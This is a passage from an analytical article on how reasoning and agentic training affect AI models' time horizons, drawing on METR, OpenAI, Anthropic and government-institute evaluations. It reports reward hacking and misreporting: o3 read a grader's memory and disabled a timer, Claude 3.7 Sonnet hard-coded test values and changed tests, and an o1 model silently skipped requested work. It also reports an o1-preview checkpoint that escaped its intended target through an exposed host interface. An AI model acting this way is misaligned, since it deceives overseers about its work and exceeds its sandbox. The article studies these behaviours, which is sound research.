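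METR therefore changed the scaffold so that the o1 models gave advice, which they were good at, and other models acted on it. Another adaptation had the scaffold choose among several options at each step. With changes like these, o1-preview's results rose from below those of the public models to about the level of the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's standard scaffold. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they were not simply a better way to run any agent. However, when a second model takes the actions, the results partly reflect that model's ability.

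In January 2025, METR reported similar tests of an early checkpoint of the full o1. The plain agent again fell short of what METR had expected. METR then used a loop in which an advisor suggests what to do next, an actor turns the advice into possible commands, and a rater scores the commands so that the best one can be run. In this loop, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task, compared with about one hour for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

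These two figures are the time limits at which people would do as well as the agent across the whole set of tasks, not time horizons. METR later put o1's time horizon at about 39 minutes. The comparison with Claude is also not quite even, because a loop that writes and rates several options uses more computation at each step than a plain agent. Still, without retraining the model, METR turned a disappointing agent into one that was ahead of Claude.

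METR thought its results understated what the models could do. It judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, and that more computation or a little extra training would raise the scores. Many failures still looked fixable when time ran out. OpenAI made them harder to fix by hiding the raw chain of thought and showing users only a summary. If an agent submits a broken command, the hidden text might show whether it misunderstood the task or merely got the format wrong, and each problem needs a different fix.

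Scaffolds made a large difference in OpenAI's own tests too. When asked to find the genetic sequence of the Ebola virus online, o1-preview succeeded in all ten attempts with a scaffold that OpenAI built, but failed all ten with a browser scaffold from the testing company Ranger. On a DNA-ordering task, the older GPT-4 Turbo succeeded every time with Ranger's scaffold, while o1-preview and GPT-4o each succeeded once. OpenAI ranked GPT-4 Turbo first on these biology tasks and o1-preview second. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because there were only three tasks and a version of o1-preview without the final safety training failed all of them in OpenAI's scaffold.

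### The American and British tests of o1

The two government institutes compared the full o1 with the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, each model acted as an agent with a command line, a Python interpreter and file-editing tools. The institutes had an early version of o1, which had faults in calling tools and formatting output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but noted that a version more optimised for tool use might do better.

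| Test | o1 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 50% | – | 67% |
| Machine learning | 2% | – | 2% |
| MLAgentBench (improving machine-learning models) | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Cybench | 34.5% | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| GAIA, middle level | 44% | 33% | 29% |
| GAIA, hardest level | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| Average, tasks under an hour | 55% | 60% | 58% |
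| Average, tasks of an hour or more | 12% | 7% | 22% |

All figures are for a single attempt. They are success rates, except for MLAgentBench, where 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means matching the best human result.

Claude was clearly ahead of o1 on software engineering, but o1 was clearly ahead on GAIA, where an agent needs tools to browse the web and read files, and reasoning to combine what it finds. On GAIA's hardest level, o1 succeeded about twice as often as Claude. On MLAgentBench, o1 matched Claude and scored twice as high as GPT-4o, which scored 24%. Any lag was therefore behind Claude and behind what o1's exam scores might have suggested, not behind OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

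Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which an agent has to break into a system or crack a cipher to find a hidden string. Given ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved every one that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. It also kept solving challenges late in the 100 messages allowed, after the other models' results had begun to level off, which one would not expect from a model that loses its way over many steps. On the British institute's own hacking tasks, Claude did slightly better, solving 90% of the easiest group within ten attempts, compared with 79% for o1.

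The averages for short and long tasks depend heavily on a few results, so they are weak evidence that o1 fell behind as tasks got longer. Among the shorter tasks, o1 succeeded only 24% of the time on Bugged Tools, where the agent has to give correct answers even if its tools malfunction, against 73% for o1-preview and 72% for Claude. The tool-calling faults in the early checkpoint are a more plausible cause than worse reasoning, since the full o1 scored much higher than o1-preview in mathematics. Without Bugged Tools, o1 would average about 58% on short tasks and Claude about 57%.

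The long-task average covers just three kinds of task, and o1 and Claude had identical results on two of them. On the third, Claude succeeded six times out of ten and o1 three times, a difference that chance could easily produce. That task was to build a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys, so the results may reflect the models' willingness to help as well as their skill. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview often refused a related request to reimplement the OpenAI service.

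On the agentic tasks that US AISI and UK AISI tested, o1 was less reliable than Claude but could complete about as many when given repeated attempts. When a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (three for GAIA), o1 solved 84% of the shorter tasks and Claude 81%, and both solved 50% of the longer ones.

### Missing ability, a poor fit or untrained habits?

Perhaps o1 lagged because it lacked some ability that long tasks require, because the scaffold suited other models better, or because nobody had trained it in the routines of working with tools. All three probably contributed, but the evidence for a missing ability is the weakest.

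In OpenAI's hacking tests, the o1 models often had good ideas but carried them out badly, and they sometimes stuck with a strategy that had failed. The final o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school challenges within 12 attempts but none of the college ones. In other tests, it occasionally passed an automatic check on a difficult task, such as setting up a server to run a particular language model. OpenAI read through those attempts and found a problem that better formatting would not have fixed. The model had left out major parts of the work without saying so, in several cases by using an easier language model than the one requested.

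However, o1-preview sometimes adapted very well over many steps. In one hacking challenge, the program it was supposed to attack failed to start. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left the host machine's control interface open. It used the interface to list the running programs and tried to work out why its target was broken. When it could not repair the target, it launched a modified copy that printed the hidden string, and read it from the logs. OpenAI described this as reward hacking, but it also required persistence, correct use of unfamiliar tools and a change of plan, the abilities o1-preview supposedly lacked.

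METR's scaffold changes are the best evidence that o1-preview and the standard scaffold were a poor fit, because the changes helped o1-preview a lot and other models much less. The British institute's software tests may have had a similar problem. Before the main tests, the institute checked the agent used in those tests for serious faults by running it on Claude and GPT-4o, so it could have missed faults that affected only o1. But a poor fit doesn't explain why o1-preview needed scaffold changes when Claude did well in METR's standard scaffold.

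Missing tool training would explain this. OpenAI stated that it had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files. As one would expect, METR found that the model made sensible plans and wrote good code in a single step but had trouble with tools and feedback. The advisor arrangement avoided the problem by having another model handle the tools. By mid-December, o1 had function calling and had caught up with the October Claude on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also reported that o1 succeeded on 73.5% of retail tasks and 54.2% of airline tasks in TAU-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent and uses tools to look up or change records. But the full o1 was also a better reasoner than o1-preview, so the improvement cannot all be credited to tool training.

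DeepSeek-V3 had similar problems to o1, although it is a general chat model rather than a reasoning model. DeepSeek built its separate reasoning model, R1, on the same base. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* describes tests on 83 tasks, 76 of them from the earlier o1-preview tests. V3 could program and answer questions, but it seemed not to have been trained as an agent. It repeated failed actions many times and sometimes hallucinated command output. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models, but V3 needed the more elaborate Triframe. Poor performance in a simple scaffold is therefore not limited to reasoning models, and a lack of agentic training is a natural explanation for both cases.

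V3 also shows that a model can do well on hard questions and still be weaker as an agent. It matched the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA but did worse on METR's autonomy tasks, with a time horizon of about 30 minutes on the tasks METR used then. o1 also did better than V3 on those tasks, and GPT-4o did much worse. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, V3 needed a time budget of 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did with one hour. The comparison with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

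It is unclear how much V3 would have benefited from agentic training. METR speculated in its report that even basic agentic training could raise V3's abilities significantly, but elsewhere in the report it guessed that more elicitation, including such training, would not change the results much.

If o1-preview lagged mostly because of its tool habits, withholding agentic training did very little to prevent its use as an agent. METR had only two weeks with the model, including the early version, and brought it level with the best public model of the time by changing only the surrounding software.

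## What changed between o1 and o3?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, and also taught o3 to use tools. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than that of any other public model at the time. Because OpenAI made both changes at once, comparing o1 with o3 can't show which one lengthened the horizon. Some of OpenAI's more detailed tests suggest that better tool use explains part of the gain.

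### What OpenAI disclosed

In its launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the computation used for training and the amount of reasoning at run time by an order of magnitude. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini* puts the training computation at more than ten times o1's. OpenAI did not say how much computation it used to train o1, so the absolute amount is unknown.

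It is also unclear which part of training the factor covers. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points to a graph from the launch video that plots scores on the AIME mathematics exam against training computation, but the presenters did not explain what they had counted. The earliest version of o1 on the graph had about 10,000 times less training computation than the final o3, yet it scored around 25%. A model with so little training in total could hardly do mathematics, so Epoch AI concludes that the graph almost certainly counts only the reinforcement learning that followed the initial training on text.

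OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. If a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, for example, the model can search for utility data, search again if it finds too little, write Python code to build a forecast, and draw a graph. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that o3 had once made 600 tool calls in a row (Buntz, 2025). This tool use was a large change from o1-preview, which OpenAI had not trained to run code or edit files. But OpenAI said that o3 typically answered in under a minute, and it did not describe any training on software tasks that take people hours.

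### Why the two models cannot separate the two kinds of training

To measure the effect of one kind of training, one needs two models that differ only in that kind. With two kinds there are four possible combinations, and OpenAI released models for two of them:

| | Little or no tool training | Tool training |
|---|---|---|
| o1's amount of reinforcement learning | o1 | none released |
| About ten times as much | none released | o3 |

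The time horizon grew by 1.27 doublings from o1 to o3 on METR's original tasks. Either more reinforcement learning or tool training might explain all of that growth, or each might have little effect without the other. A model trained with only one of these changes would help to decide between these possibilities.

The tenfold factor probably covers more than reasoning training. OpenAI taught o3 to use tools through reinforcement learning, so o3's total presumably includes those training episodes. If they made up half of o3's total and none of o1's, reasoning training without tools grew fivefold, and if they made up nine-tenths, it did not grow at all. OpenAI did not publish the split.

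The amount of reasoning at run time rose as well. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord uses the benchmark scores of OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a 100-fold increase in run-time reasoning. If that relation also holds for smaller increases, growing both tenfold would produce a gain that comes about one-third from training and two-thirds from longer reasoning. The estimate may not apply to time horizons, though, because it is based on benchmark scores. Longer reasoning also can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI found that o3 beat o1 even at equal cost and speed. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better data or algorithms, rather than more computation, caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

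### Signs that tool use mattered

The clearest sign of change comes from a hacking test in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The agent had to break into a small online shop's simulated network and steal data from its cloud storage. No model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan of the attack. When given partial code for the solution, o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly reliably, while OpenAI's earlier models struggled and sometimes did not read the code properly.

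Once a model has the code, it has much less to work out about the attack. It mostly has to stay on the task and run complicated commands correctly through a remote connection. OpenAI credits the improvement to better tool use and instruction following, and gives a similar explanation for o3's results on hacking-competition challenges. o3 solved 68% of the college-level challenges within 12 attempts, while the final o1-preview had solved none at that level.

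These are OpenAI's interpretations of the results, not experiments that varied the training. A model might also handle tools better because reasoning training made it more careful. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, thezvi, who is outside OpenAI, reached a similar view, calling o3 modestly more intelligent and its tool use the more important advance. That is a reasonable reading of the hacking results, but it doesn't show which training improved tool use.

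### METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini

METR had 15 days to test early versions of both models, about as long as it had with o1-preview. OpenAI also shared some of its own results and background to help METR interpret them. METR used almost 200 tasks, most from HCAST, and reported separately on five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Because it had added some HCAST tasks and fixed others, it also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated set.

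On this set, o3 had a horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes, o4-mini about 1 hour 15 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54 minutes. METR found that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. o4-mini is smaller than o3 but had much the same kinds of training, and its horizon was still well above Claude's. This suggests that o3's long horizon did not depend mainly on its size.

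The two OpenAI models also solved some tasks longer than an hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved, including tasks longer than four hours on which no model METR had previously tested did well. So the longer horizon did not come only from fewer mistakes on short tasks. The OpenAI models had a larger token budget than Claude, but METR staff doubted that this made much difference.

METR wrote in its report that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation could raise the scores (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). That was a real possibility, because o1-preview's results had improved greatly with a different scaffold.

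### Better on HCAST than on RE-Bench

On the five RE-Bench tasks, o3 did worse than some other models. In an online discussion of the results, a METR researcher guessed that o3's training tasks were more like HCAST than RE-Bench, but allowed for other explanations. The guess is plausible because a typical HCAST task has the same form as an agentic training episode, while far fewer training tasks probably resemble RE-Bench's long, open-ended problems.

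OpenAI's tests partly fit this explanation. When the models had to reproduce the company's own past code changes, which hidden tests check automatically, o3 scored highest, at 44%. On PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, o3 scored 18% and o1 about 23%. This is what we would expect if o3 had practised mostly on well-specified programming. But o4-mini, which OpenAI also trained to use tools, scored 24% on PaperBench, and it is unclear why the training tasks would have lowered o3's score but not o4-mini's.

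o3's RE-Bench results also come from only five tasks, so METR staff advised against reading much into them. With so few tasks, one unusual result can change the average a great deal. Reward hacking makes the comparison harder, because o3 cheated far more on RE-Bench than on HCAST.

### How often o3 cheated

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30% there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

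Some of the methods were elaborate. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and a grader would compare the program's output with a correct answer and time it. The code o3 wrote searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

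When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. METR also added instructions to another task, such as not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

METR found the cheating in two ways. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of any task where it had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output and flag suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs from the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's review found two more, and the search for high scores found another one. Neither method caught everything, so o3's true cheating rates may be higher.

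METR counted successful cheating as a score of zero. That probably lowered o3's horizon by less than ten minutes, as a rough calculation shows. HCAST tasks range from one minute to about 30 hours, a span of about 11 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spread over that span, each doubling of the horizon would raise the overall success rate by about one-eleventh, or 9 percentage points. OpenAI puts attempted cheating at roughly 1% of all o3's runs. Counting all of those as successes would add

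$$\frac{0.01}{1/11} \approx 0.11 \text{ doublings},$$

which would lengthen a 90-minute horizon to about 97 minutes. The same method gives a difference of 0.40 doublings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR re-scored 14 of 385 attempts. The actual difference was 0.47, so the method seems accurate enough for this purpose.

On RE-Bench the scoring rule could matter much more. If three runs in ten score zero for cheating and the model does as well as usual on the other seven, its average falls by 30%. Part of o3's weakness there may therefore reflect a tendency to cheat rather than a lack of research skill. There is no way to know how well o3 would have done in those runs without cheating.

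### What the cheating reveals about training

METR takes o3's behaviour as evidence that it learned to cheat during training. METR's tests don't reward a model for its score, so o3 must have learned the habit elsewhere, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score. METR presumes that its tasks resemble the ones developers train on, which would explain why the habit carried over.

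This supports the view that o3 had a lot of training on automatically scored tasks and could exploit the scoring in some of them. It doesn't show whether those tasks were single-step problems or long episodes with tools. A model could learn the graphics processor trick in reasoning training, without any back-and-forth with a computer, by submitting code that interferes with the grader when the grader runs it. METR saw similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the cheating did not begin with o3's tool training.

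On a task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. The habit suggests that some of o3's training tasks left the answers where its code could read them. But code written in a single-step answer can read files too, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

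The rate of cheating is also a poor measure of how closely a test resembles the training. By that measure, RE-Bench would be much closer to o3's training than HCAST, the opposite of the METR researcher's guess. METR suggests simpler reasons for the higher rate on RE-Bench. The model could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The tasks were also harder, and METR used different scaffolds.

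### A forecast of two doubling times

In the same online discussion, METR's Thomas Kwa forecast that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that developers can use for reinforcement learning, and expected the long-term rate of every seven months on more realistic tasks. The gap between models' abilities on well-defined tasks and in METR's own code seemed to be growing. Kwa also thought the cheating showed that reinforcement learning could produce behaviour of no use in realistic work. He acknowledged that the pattern would break at some point, for example if developers got better at training models on realistic tasks.

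*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a LessWrong discussion, used the two rates to estimate when agents will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Reaching that length from 90 minutes requires 6.8 doublings, which would take just under two years at one doubling every three and a half months, or just under four years at one every seven months.

For well-defined tasks, later results fit the forecast fairly well:

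| Measurement | Suite | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, up to August | TH1 | 4.4 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.2 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 3.8 |
| METR's November 2026 trend | TH2 | 3.6 |

The first figure is from ryan_greenblatt and the last is from Kinniment and colleagues. The middle two use the 121-minute horizon for o3 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Progress was slower than Kwa forecast for most of 2025, but Opus 4.6 caught up with the forecast. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon alone is consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from about two to seven months, so the TH2 trend is better evidence. Kwa also estimated that if horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, they would reach 16 hours in another year, too long for HCAST to measure. In May 2026, 13 months after o3, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

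The forecast for realistic tasks is much harder to check. The closest test is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, covering 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the models' scores to that rate.

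After this adjustment, the share of model solutions that reviewers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests, and it rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. Kwa predicted slower growth, but the standard error on that difference is 5.5 points, and METR calls the evidence weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the reviewers' acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

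The reviewers' decisions also don't give a time horizon, so they can't confirm or refute a doubling time of seven months. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually do, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Epoch AI's evidence for faster progress is also limited, because it comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

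## What do the Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 show?

Anthropic prioritized practical work over competition mathematics when it developed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it promoted Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for programming and long-running tasks. Claude models had longer time horizons than OpenAI's in February 2025, trailed from April to September, and took a clear lead only in November, with Opus 4.5. If agentic training were the main cause of long horizons, one might expect Claude to have led for most of the year. But Anthropic also trained these models to reason at length, and OpenAI was training its models to use tools by then, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

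### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, can answer at once or first write a long chain of thought, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) describes it as Anthropic's first model explicitly trained to do better by using more tokens at run time. Anthropic launched Claude Code on the same day as the model. It is a command-line tool in which the model searches a project, edits files and runs tests.

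In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, its announcement of the model, Anthropic wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to real-world tasks closer to how businesses use language models. This is limited evidence of agentic training, because the model could still have had a great deal of training on competition problems, and many business tasks, such as summarising a contract or writing a single function, need only one response.

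Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* confirms that the company used reinforcement learning to train extended thinking. The rest of its account of training covers the sources of text, human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. It does not state how much computation Anthropic used, list the reinforcement learning tasks or give the share of tasks that involved tools.

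When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as a programming agent, it sometimes wrote code that returned only the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match the code's output. It usually did this after writing several general solutions, running the tests and failing to fix the errors. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and its automatic classifiers had found the same pattern in training transcripts. Some of the training therefore almost certainly consisted of programming tasks with many steps, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much.

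In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic credits extended thinking and "agent training" together for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress as an agent, including its better scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. The model started only somewhat ahead of its predecessor on OSWorld, but its lead grew as both took more steps. It also beat three bosses in the video game Pokémon Red, where earlier Sonnet models got stuck very early and Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins.

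One would expect agentic training to teach a model to use extra steps well. But the earlier models also lacked extended thinking, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between o1 and o3.

### METR's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR published a preliminary evaluation of the model on 4 April 2025. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the evaluation as a partnership with the developer, and METR accepts no payment for such work. METR found no significant evidence of dangerous autonomous abilities but was impressed by the model's AI research skills on a subset of RE-Bench. It considered these skills central to important threats and recommended monitoring them closely.

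The problems in that subset give the model accurate feedback on its performance. An agent with a reliable score can try changes and keep those that raise it. Without one, it has to judge the quality of its own work, which is often the harder part of research. METR's result is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could improve a solution by trial and error, but weaker evidence that it could do research where nobody supplies a score.

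Anthropic's own tests were less favorable. It ran four RE-Bench problems, including the one with scrambled embeddings, and scored them on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is an expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, only slightly higher than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the difference was within the noise. These results do not contradict METR's, because Anthropic used a modified selection of problems and warned that infrastructure differences made the scores not directly comparable.

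One of Anthropic's transcripts shows both the skill and its limits. The model had to speed up a C++ program that trains a neural network. It measured the program, found the slow parts and made it seven times faster with all tests passing, while the human reference solution made it four times faster. The model then made further changes that broke some of the tests, and instead of returning to the fast version, it hard-coded the expected values. The final program took about 82 seconds per iteration, compared with about 20 seconds at the start.

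Failures like this one lower a model's results on long tasks even when it has the technical knowledge it needs. Either better reasoning or more practice in deciding when to stop might have led the model to go back to its best version.

On ordinary programming, Anthropic's results roughly agree with METR's horizon of about an hour. To test whether the model could do tasks of two to eight hours, Anthropic selected 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 23% of them. This is between the success rates that METR's curve gives for two-hour tasks (36%) and eight-hour tasks (15%), assuming a 60-minute horizon and the slope of 0.57 from the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max example.

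### From Claude 4 to Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4*, both can use tools during extended thinking, alternating between reasoning and actions such as web searches. They can also run several tools at once and, if a developer gives them access to files, save notes for later, as Opus 4 did when it wrote itself a navigation guide while playing Pokémon. These features combine reasoning and tool use so closely that it makes little sense to ask which one a training episode improves.

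Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Anthropic reported the higher of each model's scores with and without extended thinking, and on this test both models scored higher without it. The models evidently did not need a long chain of thought to perform well as programming agents, although reasoning training may have improved their answers in both modes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives even less detail about training than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its training section lists human feedback, Constitutional AI, the training of selected character traits, and pretraining on large amounts of data. It does not state the amount of computation or the mix of tasks, and it does not mention agentic training. Yet Anthropic reported elsewhere that both models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts on agentic tasks prone to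 them, so the company was clearly working on how its models behave as agents.

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August. Its *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) presents the model as an upgrade "on agentic tasks, real-world coding, and reasoning", which favours neither emphasis. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), saw only "very small incremental gains" in Anthropic's benchmarks. He lists a rise from 72.5% to 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 39.2% to 43.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. Anthropic had reported a Terminal-Bench score of 43.2% for Opus 4 in May, so differences in how it ran the test may change the score by as much as the whole improvement.

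METR measured a horizon of 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 on TH1, a third longer than the 86 minutes for Opus 4. The small improvements may have added up over many steps, or the difference may be partly noise. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow either explanation.

Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports a leading score of 61.4% on OSWorld and describes the model as staying focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR put its horizon at 122 minutes on TH1, barely above Opus 4.1's.

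### Why a 30-hour run does not mean a 30-hour horizon

The long runs are Anthropic's most striking evidence of its models' autonomy. The Japanese company Rakuten had Opus 4 restructure an open-source project's code, and Rakuten's AI manager, Yusuke Kaji, said in a statement published by Anthropic that the model had "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours". Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours and produced an entire software application with minimal oversight. Opus 4's time horizon is 101 minutes on TH1.1, and Sonnet 4.5's is 122 minutes on TH1.

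A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs, and neither Rakuten's account nor Anthropic's includes the human time. In seven hours, a fast agent might do several days of human work, or it might spend much of that time waiting for tests and fixing its own mistakes.

The long runs are also individual cases that the companies chose to publicise, and one success on a long task is quite compatible with a short horizon. Suppose Rakuten's task would have taken a person seven hours. With the slope of 0.57 again, the chance that Opus 4 completes a typical task of that length is

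$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.57\,\log_2(101/420)}} \approx 0.24.$$

If ten customers each tried a different seven-hour task, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.76^{10}$, or about 94%, so Anthropic would very likely have had a success to report. For Sonnet 4.5, the same curve gives about a 10% chance of success on a 30-hour task, but this estimate is little more than a guess because the task is so far beyond the model's horizon.

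The kind of work also matters. Restructuring code often means making similar changes in many files, and a programmer can build and test an application's features one at a time. Such work may be closer to many short tasks, in METR's sense, than to one long one. It is hard to tell how far this applies to the 30-hour run because Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks (Edwards, 2025, *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*).

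Growth in running times is therefore weak evidence of growth in horizons. Reported running times rose from seven hours to 30 in four months, or 2.1 doublings, while the TH1 horizon rose by only 0.5 doublings from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The seven hours were also one customer's experience, not a measured limit, so Opus 4 might have been able to run for longer.

In everyday use, by contrast, Claude runs for much less time than its estimated horizon. Anthropic's research on agent autonomy, quoted on the website Ftrain, found that only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. Anthropic compared this with METR's estimate of nearly five hours, but noted that METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. Running time depends heavily on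 how people use a model, so it is a poor substitute for a time horizon, whether it is longer or shorter.

### Did the emphasis on practical work pay off?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weaker than o1 at competition mathematics. With extended thinking, it scored 61.3% on the 2024 AIME exam, according to Buntz, while OpenAI reported 74.4% for o1 in a single attempt. Anthropic raised Claude's score to 80.0% by generating 256 responses and selecting one with a learned scoring model, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. That was still below the scores in *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* of 83.3% for o1 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. On the easier MATH 500 problems, Claude scored 96.2%, which was competitive with OpenAI's models.

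These results fit Anthropic's statement that it had put less into competition problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a longer horizon than o1, so at that point the company with the weaker mathematics scores had the better agent. The advantage did not last, as the TH1 horizons of models from about the same months show:

| Claude model | OpenAI model | Claude horizon (minutes) | OpenAI horizon (minutes) | Claude's lead in doublings |
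|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet, February | o1, December 2024 | 56 | about 39 | 0.52 |
| Opus 4, May | o3, April | 86 | 94 | −0.13 |
| Opus 4.1, August | GPT-5, August | 114 | 138 | −0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5, September | GPT-5, August | 122 | 138 | −0.18 |
| Opus 4.5, November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 289 | 173 | 0.74 |

Even the lead in February may have nothing to do with Anthropic's priorities, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 81 days after o1. A model released that much later would be about 0.4 doublings ahead at the long-term pace of one doubling every seven months, and 0.8 doublings ahead at OpenAI's pace from o1-preview to o3. The actual lead lies between these two figures.

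The comparison between Opus 4 and o3 fits less well with the idea that an agentic emphasis lengthens horizons. Opus 4 came out 36 days after o3, and Anthropic promoted it for tasks with thousands of steps, but METR estimated its time horizon on TH1.1 at 101 minutes, compared with 121 for o3. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% range for the gap runs from a lead of 0.8 doublings for o3 to a lead of 0.3 for Opus 4, so the two models are best treated as tied.

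The tie counts against the idea that one can predict which model has the longer horizon from what its developer emphasised in the announcement. It doesn't show that reasoning training works as well as agentic training, because o3 had both.

Claude models seem to have done better on machine-learning research than their horizons suggest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects success rates on seven research problems from METR's published run logs. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time and GPT-5 less than 40%, although GPT-5 had the longer horizon. METR rates these problems as eight-hour tasks, and on its curve a model with Sonnet 4.5's horizon would have only about a 25% chance of succeeding at a typical task of that length.

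Claude models were not the only ones to do well on RE-Bench for their horizon. xAI's Grok 4 succeeded 44% of the time with a horizon of only 109 minutes on TH1. Seven problems are also too few to infer what any developer trained on. These results therefore don't show that Anthropic trained its models on research tasks, even when combined with METR's praise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why one kind of training cannot claim the gain of Opus 4.5

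Opus 4.5 finally gave Anthropic a clear lead. Its TH1 horizon was 1.24 doublings longer than Sonnet 4.5's, or 0.72 doublings longer on the evaluation software METR adopted later. If agentic training had been the main difference between the two models, this would be strong evidence that it lengthens time horizons.

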